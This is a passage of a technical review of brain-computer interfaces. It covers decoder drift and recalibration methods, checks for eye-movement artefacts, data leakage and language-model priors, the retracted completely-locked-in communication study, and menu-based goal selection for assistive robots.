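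UCSF (2025) announced that the device had worked for a record seven months "without needing to be adjusted". The decoder's weights did stay fixed, but the announcement omits that almost one in four attempts at the main task failed after the first month. It also puts the previous limit at a day or two, which is too low, because Wilson's team cites an earlier stroke patient who controlled a cursor through surface electrodes for about a month.

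The experiment is still the best evidence that a decoder for a physical arm can last for months, though it comes from one person in a laboratory. US regulations required the arm to stay at least six feet away from the participant, so the study couldn't test feeding, drinking or other tasks close to his body. The team also recorded from a man with end-stage ALS, but had too little time with him to test the robot.

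### Aligning new recordings with old ones

Alignment adjusts new data to suit an old decoder, and the user needn't follow prompts. If each moment of brain activity is plotted as a point, a day's recording forms a cloud. The software looks for a rotation Q that lays the new cloud over the old one, then uses D(Qx) as the command, where x is the new activity and D is the old decoder.

This can fail when the cloud is too symmetrical. Someone who moves a cursor equally often in every direction may produce activity shaped like a ring, which looks the same after a quarter turn. The software can then match "up" to "right" without detecting the error. Differences in behaviour could also mislead it, for example if the user moved in all directions on Monday but spent Tuesday scrolling down a page.

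Alignment works best between days that are close together, so Wilson and colleagues tried aligning each day to the one before. But each alignment adds an error that nothing later removes. If each daily alignment were off by 5 degrees in a random direction, the typical error after 60 days would be about 39 degrees (5 × √60). In the team's two-month simulation, a user with chained alignment took twice as long to reach targets as one who calibrated every day, and couldn't control the cursor at all in some sessions.

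*Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for alignment. The researchers aligned recordings from two people who imagined reaching towards targets over 1,106 and 871 days, and concluded that the underlying patterns remained stable for years. However, their technique, canonical correlation analysis, needs matching samples from both days. Repeating the same imagined reaches provides these samples, but ordinary use doesn't.

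### Retraining on inferred intentions

A decoder can also be retrained on labels inferred from its own output, which only requires the user to keep using the device. The software guesses what the user was trying to do, then retrains the decoder as if the guess were correct.

Wilson's version divides the screen into a 20 × 20 grid of possible targets. A hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from noisy observations, uses the cursor's position and decoded velocity to find the most likely sequence of targets. It also assigns a confidence to each target, and retraining gives less weight to the doubtful ones. In a four-week live test with the man whose signals drifted quickly, this method consistently beat a fixed decoder and usually beat alignment. In the two-month simulation, it took 1.50 seconds per target, about the same as the 1.54 seconds for daily calibration with known targets.

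A decoder that retrains on its own labels risks reinforcing its own mistakes. Suppose it separates two commands by the strength of one brain rhythm, with "down" at 2, "select" at 6 and the boundary halfway between them at 4. If both values rise by 1 overnight, to 3 and 7, the decoder still labels every attempt correctly, and retraining moves the boundary to 5. If it retrains every day, it can follow a total rise of 3 over three days. But if the user spends those three days in hospital without the device, the values are 5 and 9 when the user returns, both above the old boundary of 4. The decoder now labels every "down" as "select", and retraining on those labels reinforces the error. More data labeled by the decoder won't help, because none of it is labeled "down".

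In Wilson's results, too, retraining in one step after a long gap failed, while frequent retraining kept up with the drift. Retraining could correct even large errors when a simulated user was steering, because the user would redirect a cursor that went the wrong way and eventually reach the target, showing where the earlier, badly decoded movements had been aimed. On old recordings, where nobody could react to the retrained decoder, the method failed once tuning had rotated by roughly 90 degrees.

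A robot that helps to complete movements could weaken this safeguard. If its software chooses a cup and guides the arm to it, the arm's arrival may be poor evidence of what the user wanted. If the software chooses wrongly and the user is too tired to object, recalibration would train the decoder to repeat the mistake.

Asking the user to confirm the labels reduces this risk. The man in Card's study rated each sentence after the decoder produced it, and the software retrained the decoder on the ones he marked as correct. It held back about a third of new sentences as a test and kept an update only if the decoder did better on them. It also mixed in data from earlier days so that one unusual session couldn't dominate the training. However, the user has to rate every sentence, and a decoder that keeps changing after sale complicates regulatory approval.

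### When the user and the decoder both learn

In co-adaptation, the user learns to control the decoder while the decoder adapts to the user's brain signals. Ganguly and Carmena (2009) found in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* that, with practice alone, the brain activity used to control a prosthetic device settles into a stable pattern that is easy to recall and resists interference.

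In the UCSF arm study, both the user and the decoder learned. Before the man used the arm, he imagined seven movements, and a decoder identified them with 68.5% accuracy when he got no feedback. Accuracy rose to 80.1% when he could see the decoder's output live, and to 85.7% after the researchers updated the decoder with the new data. His brain activity for each movement was also about four times less variable with feedback.

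But an update can also work against a habit the user has just learned. Someone whose robotic arm veers right may learn to aim left. If the software corrects the veer overnight, the next morning's reach will go too far left. Updates are therefore safer to introduce while the user is practising than while they are holding a hot drink.

During co-adaptive training, the Freiburg researchers retrained the network in the two-second break after each prompted attempt. Accuracy was 63.0% on cued recordings before this training and 76.9% afterward in an uncued live test scored from participants' instructions. In the live test, the researchers counted a step that repaired an earlier mistake as correct if its purpose was clear, and ignored idle periods except while the robot was carrying out a task. Live commands also pooled several predictions, which raises accuracy even without learning. Because there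 was no comparison group using an unchanged network, the results cannot show how much of the 13.9-point rise came from co-adaptation.

### Nearly two years at home

The longest test of these methods in daily life is Card's study of the man with ALS. He joined the trial in 2023 at age 45, when he could still move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck. Surgeons placed four arrays, with 256 electrodes in total, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. One decoder turned his attempts to speak into text, and others turned imagined hand movements into cursor movements and clicks.

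He used the system on 444 of 653 days, for more than 3,800 hours, including time when it was on but idle. For the first nine months, a research assistant had to set it up. His carers then took over, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day. Setup took about 20 minutes. Judging by the daily averages, roughly 300 of the total hours came from the first nine months. With the system, he kept a full-time job and communicated at 56 words a minute, compared with fewer than seven using a head-controlled mouse or an interpreter.

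The study's headline accuracy is that he rated 92% of 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct.

| His rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct immediately | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

"Mostly correct" meant that at least about two-thirds of the words were right. For example, he put "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" in this category. About 14,000 sentences were incorrect, or about 32 per day of use.

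The decoder did much better in tests where he repeated sentences from a screen. It got 99.2% of words right in the best version of the test, and 96.5% when he mouthed words silently, as he usually did at home. At 96.5%, about 68% of his average-length sentences would be perfect if errors were independent, compared with the 53.3% that were perfect in daily life. Tiredness, unfamiliar topics and long utterances probably explain some of the gap, and most of his home use came before the team introduced its best decoder. The 53.3% is the more realistic guide for anyone planning a home robot.

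The study's strongest lesson for robotics is that an implanted decoder can stay useful at home for long periods with help from carers instead of engineers. After more than 19 months, over 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes, and a few minutes of calibration gave the participant a working cursor.

It provides much less evidence about controlling a robot, which he never did. He could correct text before sending it, but a robot arm may knock over a glass before its user notices a mistake. The speech decoder also used a language model to choose likely English sentences, and there is no equally rich record of what people want robot arms to do. His cursor moved in two dimensions, while an arm has to move in three and operate a gripper. He also relied on an eye tracker for most of the system's menus, which someone without reliable eye movement couldn't use.

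Speech may be a better way to instruct a robot than a decoded arm movement, because the user can check a written request before anything moves. It would be less suitable for emergencies, because a robot that waited for the decoder's final text would respond too late to "stop". Provisional words appeared within about a quarter of a second, but even the faster decoder took a median of 1.8 seconds to produce the final text after the participant finished a sentence.

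## Testing whether a command came from the person's brain

A decoder ranks one of the commands first even when its input is random numbers. A robot that moves sensibly is therefore weak evidence that its user is controlling it. The electrodes may be picking up eye movements, or the test recordings may be near copies of the training recordings. The task may leave only one sensible answer, or a language model may supply words that were not decoded from the brain signal.

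### Eye and muscle signals

The front of the eye carries a positive charge relative to the back, so the voltage on the forehead shifts whenever the eye turns. This shift is often several times larger than the motor rhythms a decoder needs, and the jaw and neck muscles add more electrical activity. These unwanted signals, called artefacts, are most harmful when they coincide with a command. For example, if the word "left" always appears on the left of the screen, participants look left while they imagine moving the left hand, and the network can learn to detect the eye movement instead of the imagined hand movement.

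Some designers deliberately use the strong signals that eye movements and blinks produce in the EEG. *Hybrid Brain–Computer Interface Techniques for Improved Classification Accuracy* describes a wheelchair whose software detected eyeball and eyelid movements with 98% accuracy, which few motor-imagery decoders approach. *Controlling a Mouse Pointer with a Single-Channel EEG Sensor* describes a cursor that needs only one electrode, placed on the forehead. The user blinks to switch the cursor between turning and moving straight ahead.

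It is harder to tell how much a decoder relies on eye movements when it wasn't designed to use them. *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, a study of EEG cursor control, found no significant differences between moving the eyes alone and moving them while also attempting an arm movement. This leaves open how much the attempted movements contributed to cursor control. It doesn't prove that eye movements controlled the cursor, because the experiment could have missed a small difference.

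Whether a decoder uses brain activity or eye movements matters, even though the user may only care that the wheelchair moves. Someone with good eye control could use an eye tracker instead, which needs no gel or surgery. The man in Card and colleagues' home study selected large on-screen tiles faster by gaze than with his implant (2.59 bits per second against 1.67), though the implant was far better for small ones. A decoder that depends on gaze without anyone realizing it will also fail when ALS reaches the eye muscles, leaving the user with no other means of control. Until then, the robot may move toward a cup whenever the user happens to look at it.

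### A task in which looking at the target doesn't help

In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, a UCLA team designed a training task that makes eye movements useless to the decoder. Participants first repeated an action, such as moving the left leg, for 20 seconds at a time while its name was on the screen. The researchers trained an initial decoder on recordings from these sessions.

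In the next stage, the action's name appeared in a box at one of eight positions around the centre of the screen. The position was unrelated to the action, so "Left Leg" could appear at the top right. Participants performed the named action while the decoder moved a cursor from the centre.

The software rotated the decoder's output so that the correct action always moved the cursor towards the box, whereas normally a decoded "left" would move it left. With "Left Leg" at the top right, a decoded "left" moved the cursor up and to the right, and the opposite action moved it away from the box. Participants could therefore see whether the decoder was identifying their action correctly, even though they were usually looking in a direction that matched a different command. A network that relied on gaze would do badly on this data, so training pushes it to use signals that accompany the action itself.

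Each box stayed on the screen for seven seconds even if the cursor reached it early. If success had ended the trial, the actions the decoder already recognised would have contributed less training data than the rest.

The team then checked whether the network had picked up gaze anyway, by trying to predict the box's position from the network's internal activity. In nine training sets from four people, accuracy on held-out data never rose consistently above 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing among eight positions.

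This is strong evidence against one artefact, but it wouldn't reveal whether a participant tenses their neck whenever they try to move their left leg, because the tension accompanies the action wherever the box is. To rule that out, researchers also need to record neck and jaw muscle activity and check whether those signals alone predict the command.

### Test data that resembles the training data

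Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers gets into the training data. In EEG it usually happens because recordings made close together in time look alike. Neighbouring windows in the Freiburg decoder, for example, shared 521 of their 522 samples. If a researcher shuffled such windows and held back a random tenth for testing, nearly every test window would have an almost identical window with the same label in the training set. The network could then score well by memorising trials. The UCLA researchers avoided this by never splitting a trial between the training and test sets.

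Keeping trials whole doesn't prevent leaks from gradual changes during a recording session. Suppose a researcher records all the "hand" trials before lunch and all the "feet" trials after. By the afternoon, the electrode gel has dried a little and the participant is sleepier, so a network can separate the two commands using only the differences between morning and afternoon recordings.

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), participants silently recalled sentences over eight days. Two EEG recordings were most alike when they came from the same person on the same day, and whether the sentence was also the same made only a small additional difference. Researchers should therefore mix the commands in random order and test the decoder on a session not used for training.

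Zhang's team tested the network on different sessions from those used for training. However, participants recalled the same sentences on several occasions, so a test sentence could still have appeared in the training data. The network might therefore score well only by recognising familiar sentences, which is much easier than decoding new ones.

### Fluent sentences from random noise

Research on turning EEG into text provides the clearest example of context revealing the answer. These systems generate a sentence word by word, using the previous words to predict the next. With a technique called teacher forcing, the software replaces the model's previous words with the correct ones before the model predicts the next. This is sensible during training, but during a test it gives the model most of the answer. For example, a model given "please bring me a glass of" can guess "water" without using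 any brain signals.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, trained several such models on EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, then trained the same models on random numbers. They tested each version on both kinds of input, using sentences not in the training data. The table gives the results for BART, a language model, on one combination of reading tasks. The score is roughly the percentage of generated words that also appear in the true sentence.

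| Trained on | Tested on | Score with teacher forcing | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words, nearly tripled the score, and the model did no better with EEG than with noise. When the correct sentence was a lukewarm verdict on a film, the model trained on EEG wrote, without teacher forcing, that someone "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", while the one trained on noise described a degree from the University of Virginia. Another language model, T5, scored about one point higher with EEG than with noise, which is far too small a difference to make communication possible.

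Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight models and also found no significant difference between EEG and noise on the same reading data. They attribute this more to the data than to the models, and report better results on their own recordings. In those recordings, the correlation between the model's output and a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG, and from 0.01 to 0.07 with noise.

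The noise figures are open to doubt because, for all eight models, they match those for the older data to the last decimal place, even though the two datasets contain different sentences. The team may have reused the old results instead of running the control again. Even if the difference is real, a correlation of 0.17 is much too weak to specify a request to a robot.

These failures can't be detected from the fluency of the output. *NeuSpeech* (2024) describes a brain-to-text model tested on Dutch. In the paper's sample outputs, the model reproduced several long sentences perfectly. In another sample, the true sentence was about a reporter interviewing a tired ballerina, but the model produced a grammatical sentence about pupils walking to school while playing purple drums, which it appears to have memorised.

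A robot can also infer the right action from its surroundings. If a cup is the only thing on the table to pick up, an arm that ignores the brain signal will succeed every time. Developers can test for this by swapping in brain signals from a different trial and leaving the scene unchanged. If the robot still does the right thing, the signals weren't controlling it.

### Words that a language model supplies

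Speech-decoding implants openly use language models. In Card's system, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which of 39 English speech sounds the man is trying to make. Language models then search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sentence. The final text appears 1.8 seconds after he finishes speaking, and this search accounts for most of that wait.

Language models can remove more than half of the errors in decoded speech. In *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria* (2021), Moses and colleagues tested a man who chose from a vocabulary of 50 words. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. The median rate was 60.5% without a language model and 25.6% with one.

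The improvement comes from combining the brain signal with a prior, the probability that the system assigns to a word before it has read the signal:

odds after decoding = odds from the brain signal × odds from the language model

Suppose an artist tries to say "bring me my quills". The brain signal favours "quills" over "pills" by 4 to 1, so without a language model the decoder would choose "quills" with 80% confidence. But a language model might rate "pills" as 200 times more likely after "bring me my". The combined odds are then 50 to 1 for "pills", and the decoder outputs the wrong word with 98% confidence. If the signal were clearer and favoured "quills" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 5 to 1 for "quills", and the decoder would output the right word.

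The language model therefore helps most with ordinary requests and does the most harm to unusual ones. Its errors are hard for a listener to spot because it replaces unlikely words with likely ones. The decoder can't output a word outside its vocabulary, such as a carer's nickname. The same tradeoff applies to a robot programmed with strong assumptions about what its user wants.

Card's participant could catch decoding errors because he read the text himself. In the sentences he corrected, he changed 12.7% of the words. He could also switch to spelling a word letter by letter. One output he marked as incorrect was a request for access to "the premium waters for the anna doll". A robot acting on that request might well have brought him a bottle of water.

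### Yes or no from people who cannot move at all

People in the completely locked-in state, usually caused by late-stage ALS, can't reliably move even their eyes. So nobody can check the decoder by watching their reaction, and they can't object if it produces an answer they didn't give.

In *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (2017), Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues reported that four people who were completely locked in, or becoming so, had answered questions. The team, led by the neuroscientist Niels Birbaumer, shone near-infrared light through the scalp to measure oxygen in the brain's blood. The patients heard statements such as "Paris is the capital of Germany" and thought "yes" or "no". The researchers trained a classifier on these known answers, then asked some patients open questions. They reported that the classifier was over 70% accurate.

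The answers mattered to families. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reached Via a Mind-Reading Device*, three of the patients answered yes to "I love to live". Medical Xpress (2017) reports that one family asked a patient whether he would agree to his daughter marrying her boyfriend, and got "no" nine times out of ten. In PLOS's *Brain-computer interface restores communication to the completely locked-in*, Birbaumer hoped that the findings would lead more patients to choose a ventilator when their breathing failed. A faulty decoder could thus influence whether other people with ALS stayed alive, while wrongly dismissing a working one would leave a conscious person with no way to communicate.

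Chaudhary and colleagues wrote that families came to trust an answer if the decoder gave it about seven times out of ten. A decoder that guessed at random would pass that test 34% of the time, but would give the same answer at least nine times out of ten only 2% of the time, so the marriage result looks more convincing. However, these percentages assume independent guesses, and if the signal had drifted towards "no" that day, the decoder would have answered "no" to almost any question.

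The reported accuracies were also selective. For three patients, the paper gives averages of 76% to 79% on feedback and open questions, but these cover only the sessions that scored above a chance threshold of up to 70%. For one patient, those sessions contained 80 of 160 statements. Even random guessing would average above 70% if researchers counted only the sessions that scored above 70%.

In *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, Spüler (2019) reanalysed the published data and found a basic statistical error. The original researchers had averaged each of 20 measurement channels over all trials and sessions, then run a t-test that treated the channels as independent, even though neighbouring channels largely measure the same blood flow. Because the channels gave such similar readings, tiny differences between "yes" and "no" looked significant.

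Spüler demonstrated the error by assigning trials to "yes" and "no" at random. The original method found a significant difference in all ten random versions, where none could exist. Correct averaging removed the difference for every patient. A new classifier averaged 49.4% accuracy and did not significantly beat chance on any of 42 days. Some of the original data and settings were unavailable, so Spüler could not explain how the team had reached 70% accuracy in live sessions. In *Thought-based interaction*, a commentary from the same day, Scherer (2019) warned that confirmation bias can make people too optimistic about new evidence.

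The German research funder DFG also investigated, and found that the researchers had not filmed all the sessions as they had described and had left out a lot of data without making this clear (*Scientific Misconduct*). The journal retracted the paper in December 2019. Its notice, *Retraction* (2019), cites misconduct and records that the researchers stood by their conclusions and refused to sign. DFG never ruled on whether such patients can communicate. In 2022, DFG and Birbaumer settled a lawsuit over the sanctions. The sanctions ended early, and no court decided whether the misconduct findings were correct.

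Members of the same group have since used an implant to produce much better evidence, reported in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022). The patient, a man with ALS, had agreed to surgery while he could still answer with his eyes. Software turned the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone, and he learned to raise its pitch for "yes" and lower it for "no". This let him choose letters as a synthetic voice read them out.

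Before spelling anything, the participant had to match high and low target tones. He got 86.6% of 5,700 trials right, compared with 50% for guessing. On the first three days of spelling, he correctly copied his own name and those of his wife and son. Later he asked for goulash soup, a beer and an evening watching *Robin Hood* with his four-year-old. A decoder picking letters at random would practically never produce such messages, so some of the output almost certainly came from him.

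How much of the text came from him is less certain. He produced intelligible text on 44 of the 107 days on which he tried, at about one character a minute. Three members of the research team judged which text was intelligible, accepting misspelled words if the family or the experimenter agreed on the meaning. People who know what a patient usually asks for can read more into garbled text than strangers can. His accuracy on the tones correlated only weakly with the intelligibility of his spelling (0.28), so passing the check did not guarantee a readable message.

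Poppe and Elger (2023), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions*, argue that letting completely locked-in people end their lives through a BCI might prolong life. Presumably, patients who trusted the option would not feel they had to end their lives while they could still move. The argument depends on the decoded answer being the patient's own, and with an error rate of 13%, a single answer is far too unreliable for such a decision.

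### Controls for studies and clinics

Shuffling the labels is the easiest control. Researchers retrain the decoder many times with the commands randomly reassigned to trials, and its accuracy with the true labels should be higher than in nearly all of the shuffled runs. But this only works if they recorded the commands in random order. If all the "hand" trials took place in the morning, shuffling individual trials breaks the link between command and time of day, so a decoder that only distinguishes morning from afternoon will pass.

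The noise test should cover the whole system, including any language model and the robot's software. The score on noise then shows how much the software can achieve without the user. The test won't reveal that a decoder relies on eye movements, because such a decoder would still score much better on real recordings than on noise. To detect this, researchers need something like the UCLA task, or a second decoder trained only on eye and muscle recordings. If the second decoder does about as well as the original, the brain signals may be adding little.

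Testing a fixed decoder on a later day exposes data leakage within a session and shows how soon the decoder will need recalibration. It does not detect artefacts that recur every day, such as eye-movement signals from a habit of glancing left.

A clinic can do most of this testing with questions whose answers it already knows, provided it asks enough of them. On a 20-question test with a pass mark of 15, a person who can communicate through a decoder that is 70% accurate would pass only 42% of the time. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 32, the same person would pass 86% of the time, and a decoder giving random answers would pass 3% of the time. The correct answer should be "yes" for half the questions, in random order. The person running the session should not know the answers, which a colleague could arrange by playing the questions to the person being tested through headphones.

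Staff should mix these questions with the open ones, because a decoder may stop working from one day to the next. If the user fails them, the open answers from that session count as unknown, not as "no". The implant team applied a similar rule to its tone test, and on 28 of 135 days it did not go on to spelling.

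## How a few unreliable signals specify a goal

A decoder that gets three in four commands right would work poorly for steering a robot arm directly. A user can still request a drink with it by using a dozen commands to build the request and letting the robot work out the movements. However, the user can only request things that the software can represent, and the software fills in any details that the request leaves out.

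### Steering the robot or choosing its goal

In *Brain–computer interfaces as new brain output pathways*, Wolpaw (2007) distinguished "process control", in which the user steers a device from moment to moment, from "goal selection", in which the user gives the software only the goal.

Wolpaw favoured goal selection because it is closer to how the body works. The cortex shares control of a reach with the spinal cord, which makes many of the fast corrections, and the cerebellum, which keeps the movement smooth. A process-control BCI bypasses the spinal cord, so the cortex has to make those corrections too. Wolpaw suspected that this was why BCI cursors moved erratically, whichever type of electrode they used. At the time, the best EEG user hit 92% of targets in about 1.9 seconds each, while the best implant users hit 86–89% in 1.5 to 2.2 seconds.

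Willsey's finger decoder and the UCSF robot arm both worked by steering alone, so process control is now realistic for at least some people with implants. For EEG, the evidence favours goal selection. *Goal Selection vs. Process Control in a Brain-Computer Interface* (Royer and He, 2009) compared the two strategies directly. A pilot study, *A Sensorimotor Rhythm based Goal Selection Brain-Computer Interface* (Royer, McCullough and He, 2009), found that goal selection worked better for both trained and untrained users. *Goal Selection vs. Process Control while Learning to Use a Brain-Computer Interface* (Royer, Rose and He, 2011) cites earlier evidence that goal selection is faster and more accurate. The one result here that favours steering comes from a simulation of arm reaching, *Velocity neurons improve performance more than goal or position neurons do*.

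Selecting a goal takes far fewer decoded outputs than steering the arm, but each error matters more. If a decoder outputs 20 velocities a second, a ten-second reach takes 200 of them, while picking one of eight cups takes three yes-or-no answers. A wrong velocity is easily corrected, but a wrong answer sends the arm to another cup, so the user needs some way to undo an answer.

Goal selection also gives the user less control over how the robot does the task. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* distinguishes choosing an act from guidance control, the ability to influence the act as it happens. Someone who has chosen "bring the cup" can't make the arm slow down near her face unless a designer has provided a command for that.

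### Building a request from menus

A user of the Freiburg service robot, for example, can specify a goal through an EEG decoder that outputs only "up", "down", "select", "back" or nothing. The robot's software keeps a database of the objects in the room, with their types, attributes and positions, and updates it using five cameras.

Suppose the user wants a bottle of water on the table. She first selects an action, "drop", which needs a robot, an object and a place. There is only one robot, so the software fills that in. For the object, the menu lists the types in the room, such as bottle, glass, cup and vase. Once she selects "bottle", it lists what the bottles contain. Each selection adds a condition to a logical description:

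bottle(x) ∧ contains(x, water)

This refers to every object x that is a bottle and contains water. She adds conditions until only one object fits, or selects an entry meaning that any of the remaining objects will do. After she specifies the place in the same way, a planner finds a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. A request to drink water may expand into fetching a cup, fetching a bottle, pouring, and bringing the cup to her mouth.

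The software decides which attribute to ask about by calculating how much information each question would provide:

H = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

Here q_i is the share of the remaining objects that fall under option i. With eight cups, a question about colour that sorts them into four pairs provides 2 bits. A question that separates one cup from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits, so colour comes first in the menu. This order keeps the number of selections low, but the formula leaves out the "down" commands needed to reach an option, and a long list of colours can require many. The order can also seem odd to someone who cares what is in the cup, not what colour it is.

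The menu leaves out anything that can't lead to an achievable goal. If every cup is out of the robot's reach, "cup" disappears. Checking every possible plan would take too long, so the software solves an easier problem in which actions never undo anything. For example, a gripper that has picked up a cup still counts as empty. This shortcut can leave an impossible goal on the menu, but it can't remove an achievable one as long as the database is correct. When "cup" is missing, the user can't tell from the menu whether there are no cups or the robot can't reach them.

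### Why a request takes two minutes

In the Freiburg team's full trial, four healthy participants issued 76.95% of commands correctly. Specifying a goal took an average of 13.5 steps and 123 seconds, and the path through the menus was 1.64 times as long as the shortest possible one.

A simple model predicts roughly this result. Let p be the probability that a command is correct. A correct command takes the user one step closer to the goal, and a wrong one takes her one step further away, because she has to undo it. The undo is also a decoded command and can go wrong in the same way. On average, each command gains p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 steps, so a goal that is n steps away needs

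expected steps = n / (2p − 1)

At 76.95% accuracy, this gives 1.86 times the shortest path. The measured figure of 1.64 is lower, probably because some errors don't need undoing. For example, "Back" may do nothing in the first menu, and a wrong selection may lead to an equally acceptable object. The model would match the measured figure if about 69% of errors needed undoing. However, the team also counted rest as correct while the robot was working, which raises the accuracy without shortening any path. Accuracy within the menus may therefore have been lower than 76.95%. If so, the model would predict a longer path and overestimate the steps by more.

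Burget and colleagues published each participant's results from the earlier, smaller trial, so the model can be checked for each person. The model predicts that the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken equals 2p − 1.

| Participant | Commands correct | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| 2 | 76.8% | 53.6% | 91.3% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 64.0% | 65.7% |
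| 4 | 63.8% | 27.6% | 34.5% |

The prediction is close for the first and third participants, fairly close for the fourth, who completed only three runs, and far off for the second. In this trial, the team counted an error each time the decoder output "rest" when the participant should have started the robot's next action. These errors lower the accuracy but don't lengthen the path through the menus, which may explain the second participant's result.

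In this model, control fails well before the decoder is reduced to guessing. The shortest path in the full trial was about eight steps, and each step took about nine seconds. At 60% accuracy, eight steps of progress would take 40 commands, or six minutes. At 55%, they would take 80 commands, or 12 minutes. At 50%, the user would take as many steps back as forward and make no progress on average. Guessing among five possible outputs would be right only 20% of the time, so a published study could call a decoder with 50% accuracy a clear success even though it couldn't operate this menu.

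### What the menus leave out

The team tested the menus separately with 20 students and university employees, who worked through five tasks in a simulated house. They had no time limit, and all finished. Most took close to the minimum number of steps on the first four tasks, and 80% rated the menus at least 3 out of 5 for intuitiveness. The participants were new to the system but could use a computer normally, so the study doesn't show how tiring the menus would be with a brain signal.

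The fifth task, giving a friend a glass of red wine, caused the most trouble. It required two requests, one to fill the glass and one to hand it over, and few participants realised this at the start. For the "pour" action, users also had to specify the liquid after they had already identified the bottle by its contents. In both cases, people had to learn how the designers had divided up the task, although the menus were meant to spare them from learning the planner's internal logic.

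The contents of the database impose a larger limit. In the simulated house, the robot could grasp, drop, give, pour, help someone drink, arrange flowers, take them out of a vase, move between rooms and approach things, but it couldn't open a window. The database recorded objects' types, colours, contents and locations, but not who owned a cup, whether it was clean or whether it had an easy handle. A user can ask for her own cup only if some other recorded attribute distinguishes it. If several objects fit a request, the planner picks one arbitrarily.

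How much detail a request needs also depends on the person. One group in the study preferred descriptions that identified an object wherever the robot was, such as "the vase containing a rose". Others were happy with "the green vase", because they assumed the robot would pick the one that was obvious from its position. An arbitrary choice suits neither group. People often leave out a detail because they think it is obvious, but the software processes the request as if they had no preference.

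A robot that stores a goal instead of a list of movements can change its plan without asking the user again. In ten runs, the team told the robot to put a cup on the table, and a person moved the cup to another shelf just as the robot was about to grasp it. The robot updated its database and made a new plan every time, and completed nine of the ten runs. It also completed nine of ten runs of a drinking task, with one of the researchers as the user. Planning and carrying out that task took about nine minutes on average, so even a perfect decoder would have saved only a small part of the wait.

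### What, how and where

*NOIR*, a system from Stanford University (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2023), lets users combine small skills instead of choosing whole tasks. It divides an intention into three parts, each with its own brain signal: what object to use, how to use it and where.

For "what", a camera finds the objects, and the user picks one by looking at it for ten seconds on an SSVEP display, where up to four objects flicker at once. For "how", the user chooses one of up to four skills, such as "pick" or "push", by imagining moving the left hand, the right hand or the legs, or by resting. For "where", the user again uses motor imagery, this time to move a cursor along one axis at a time to the exact point where the robot should act, such as the handle of a mug. The user can reject any result by clenching the jaw, which produces a strong muscle signal.

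| Part of the intention | Options | Accuracy during calibration | Accuracy during tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 4 | Not measured | 81.2% |
| How | 4 | 58.0% | 42.2% |
| Where | 2 per decision | 88.2% | 73.9% |
| Rejecting by jaw clench | 2 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a task takes five decisions, including one for the cursor on each of three axes. If errors were independent, all five would be right the first time in 14% of cases (0.812 × 0.422 × 0.739³). Yet all three healthy participants completed the 15 tasks they all attempted, and one completed five more. They needed an average of 1.83 attempts per task.

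The jaw clench makes this possible because it lets a NOIR user reliably reject a wrong result and try again. If each try is correct with probability p, a choice takes an average of 1/p tries, or 2.4 at 42.2% accuracy. At that accuracy, the Freiburg menus would never get the user to the goal, because an undo command fails as often as any other command. However, NOIR tasks took 20 minutes on average, and about 80% of that went to the user's thinking and the decoding. A more serious limitation is that NOIR's reliability depends on a muscle. A person with late ALS may not be able to clench the jaw, and the system would then depend on decisions that are wrong more than half the time.

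After decoding errors were screened out, the remaining failures occurred because participants sometimes picked a skill or a location that left the task in a state they couldn't repair. Setting a table took an average of 5.7 attempts. Choosing small skills gives users more freedom than choosing from a list of complete tasks, but it also requires them to plan.

The participants used that freedom in ways the designers hadn't planned. The robot's "pick" skill couldn't lift a book lying flat on a table, so participants pushed the book to the edge and grasped it from the side. They also used the "push" skill to cut a banana. The Freiburg menus don't allow this kind of improvisation, because their planner computes every step between the request and the result. Users could request a sliced banana only if a designer had already defined slicing.

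Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NOIR 2.0*, tried to reduce the user's effort by predicting their choices. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, pictures from one earlier run of a task. The model matched the current scene to a moment in that run and proposed the object and skill that had come next. Its proposals were right 94% of the time on stored images and 83% in use.

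The paper reports that the new system completed tasks 46% faster than the original, but it was already 44% faster without prediction, so better decoding accounts for nearly all of the gain. Prediction shortened two of the three tasks and lengthened the third, pouring tea, from 8.9 to 12.6 minutes. The test had a single healthy participant, so either change could be due to chance. The method also assumes that the user wants the same steps as last time. If she now wants to add the milk first, she has to reject the proposed step and choose herself, which takes more effort than accepting it.

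### Changing what a signal means

A few signals can also specify more commands if their meaning depends on context. *Brain-Language-Action (BLA) Models* (Plashchinsky, 2026) does this with written instructions. A small language model receives an EEG recording of one of four imagined movements and a text that assigns a different drone command to each movement. Imagining a left-hand movement means "forward" under one text and "ascend" under another. With seven drone commands, there are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 840 possible assignments.

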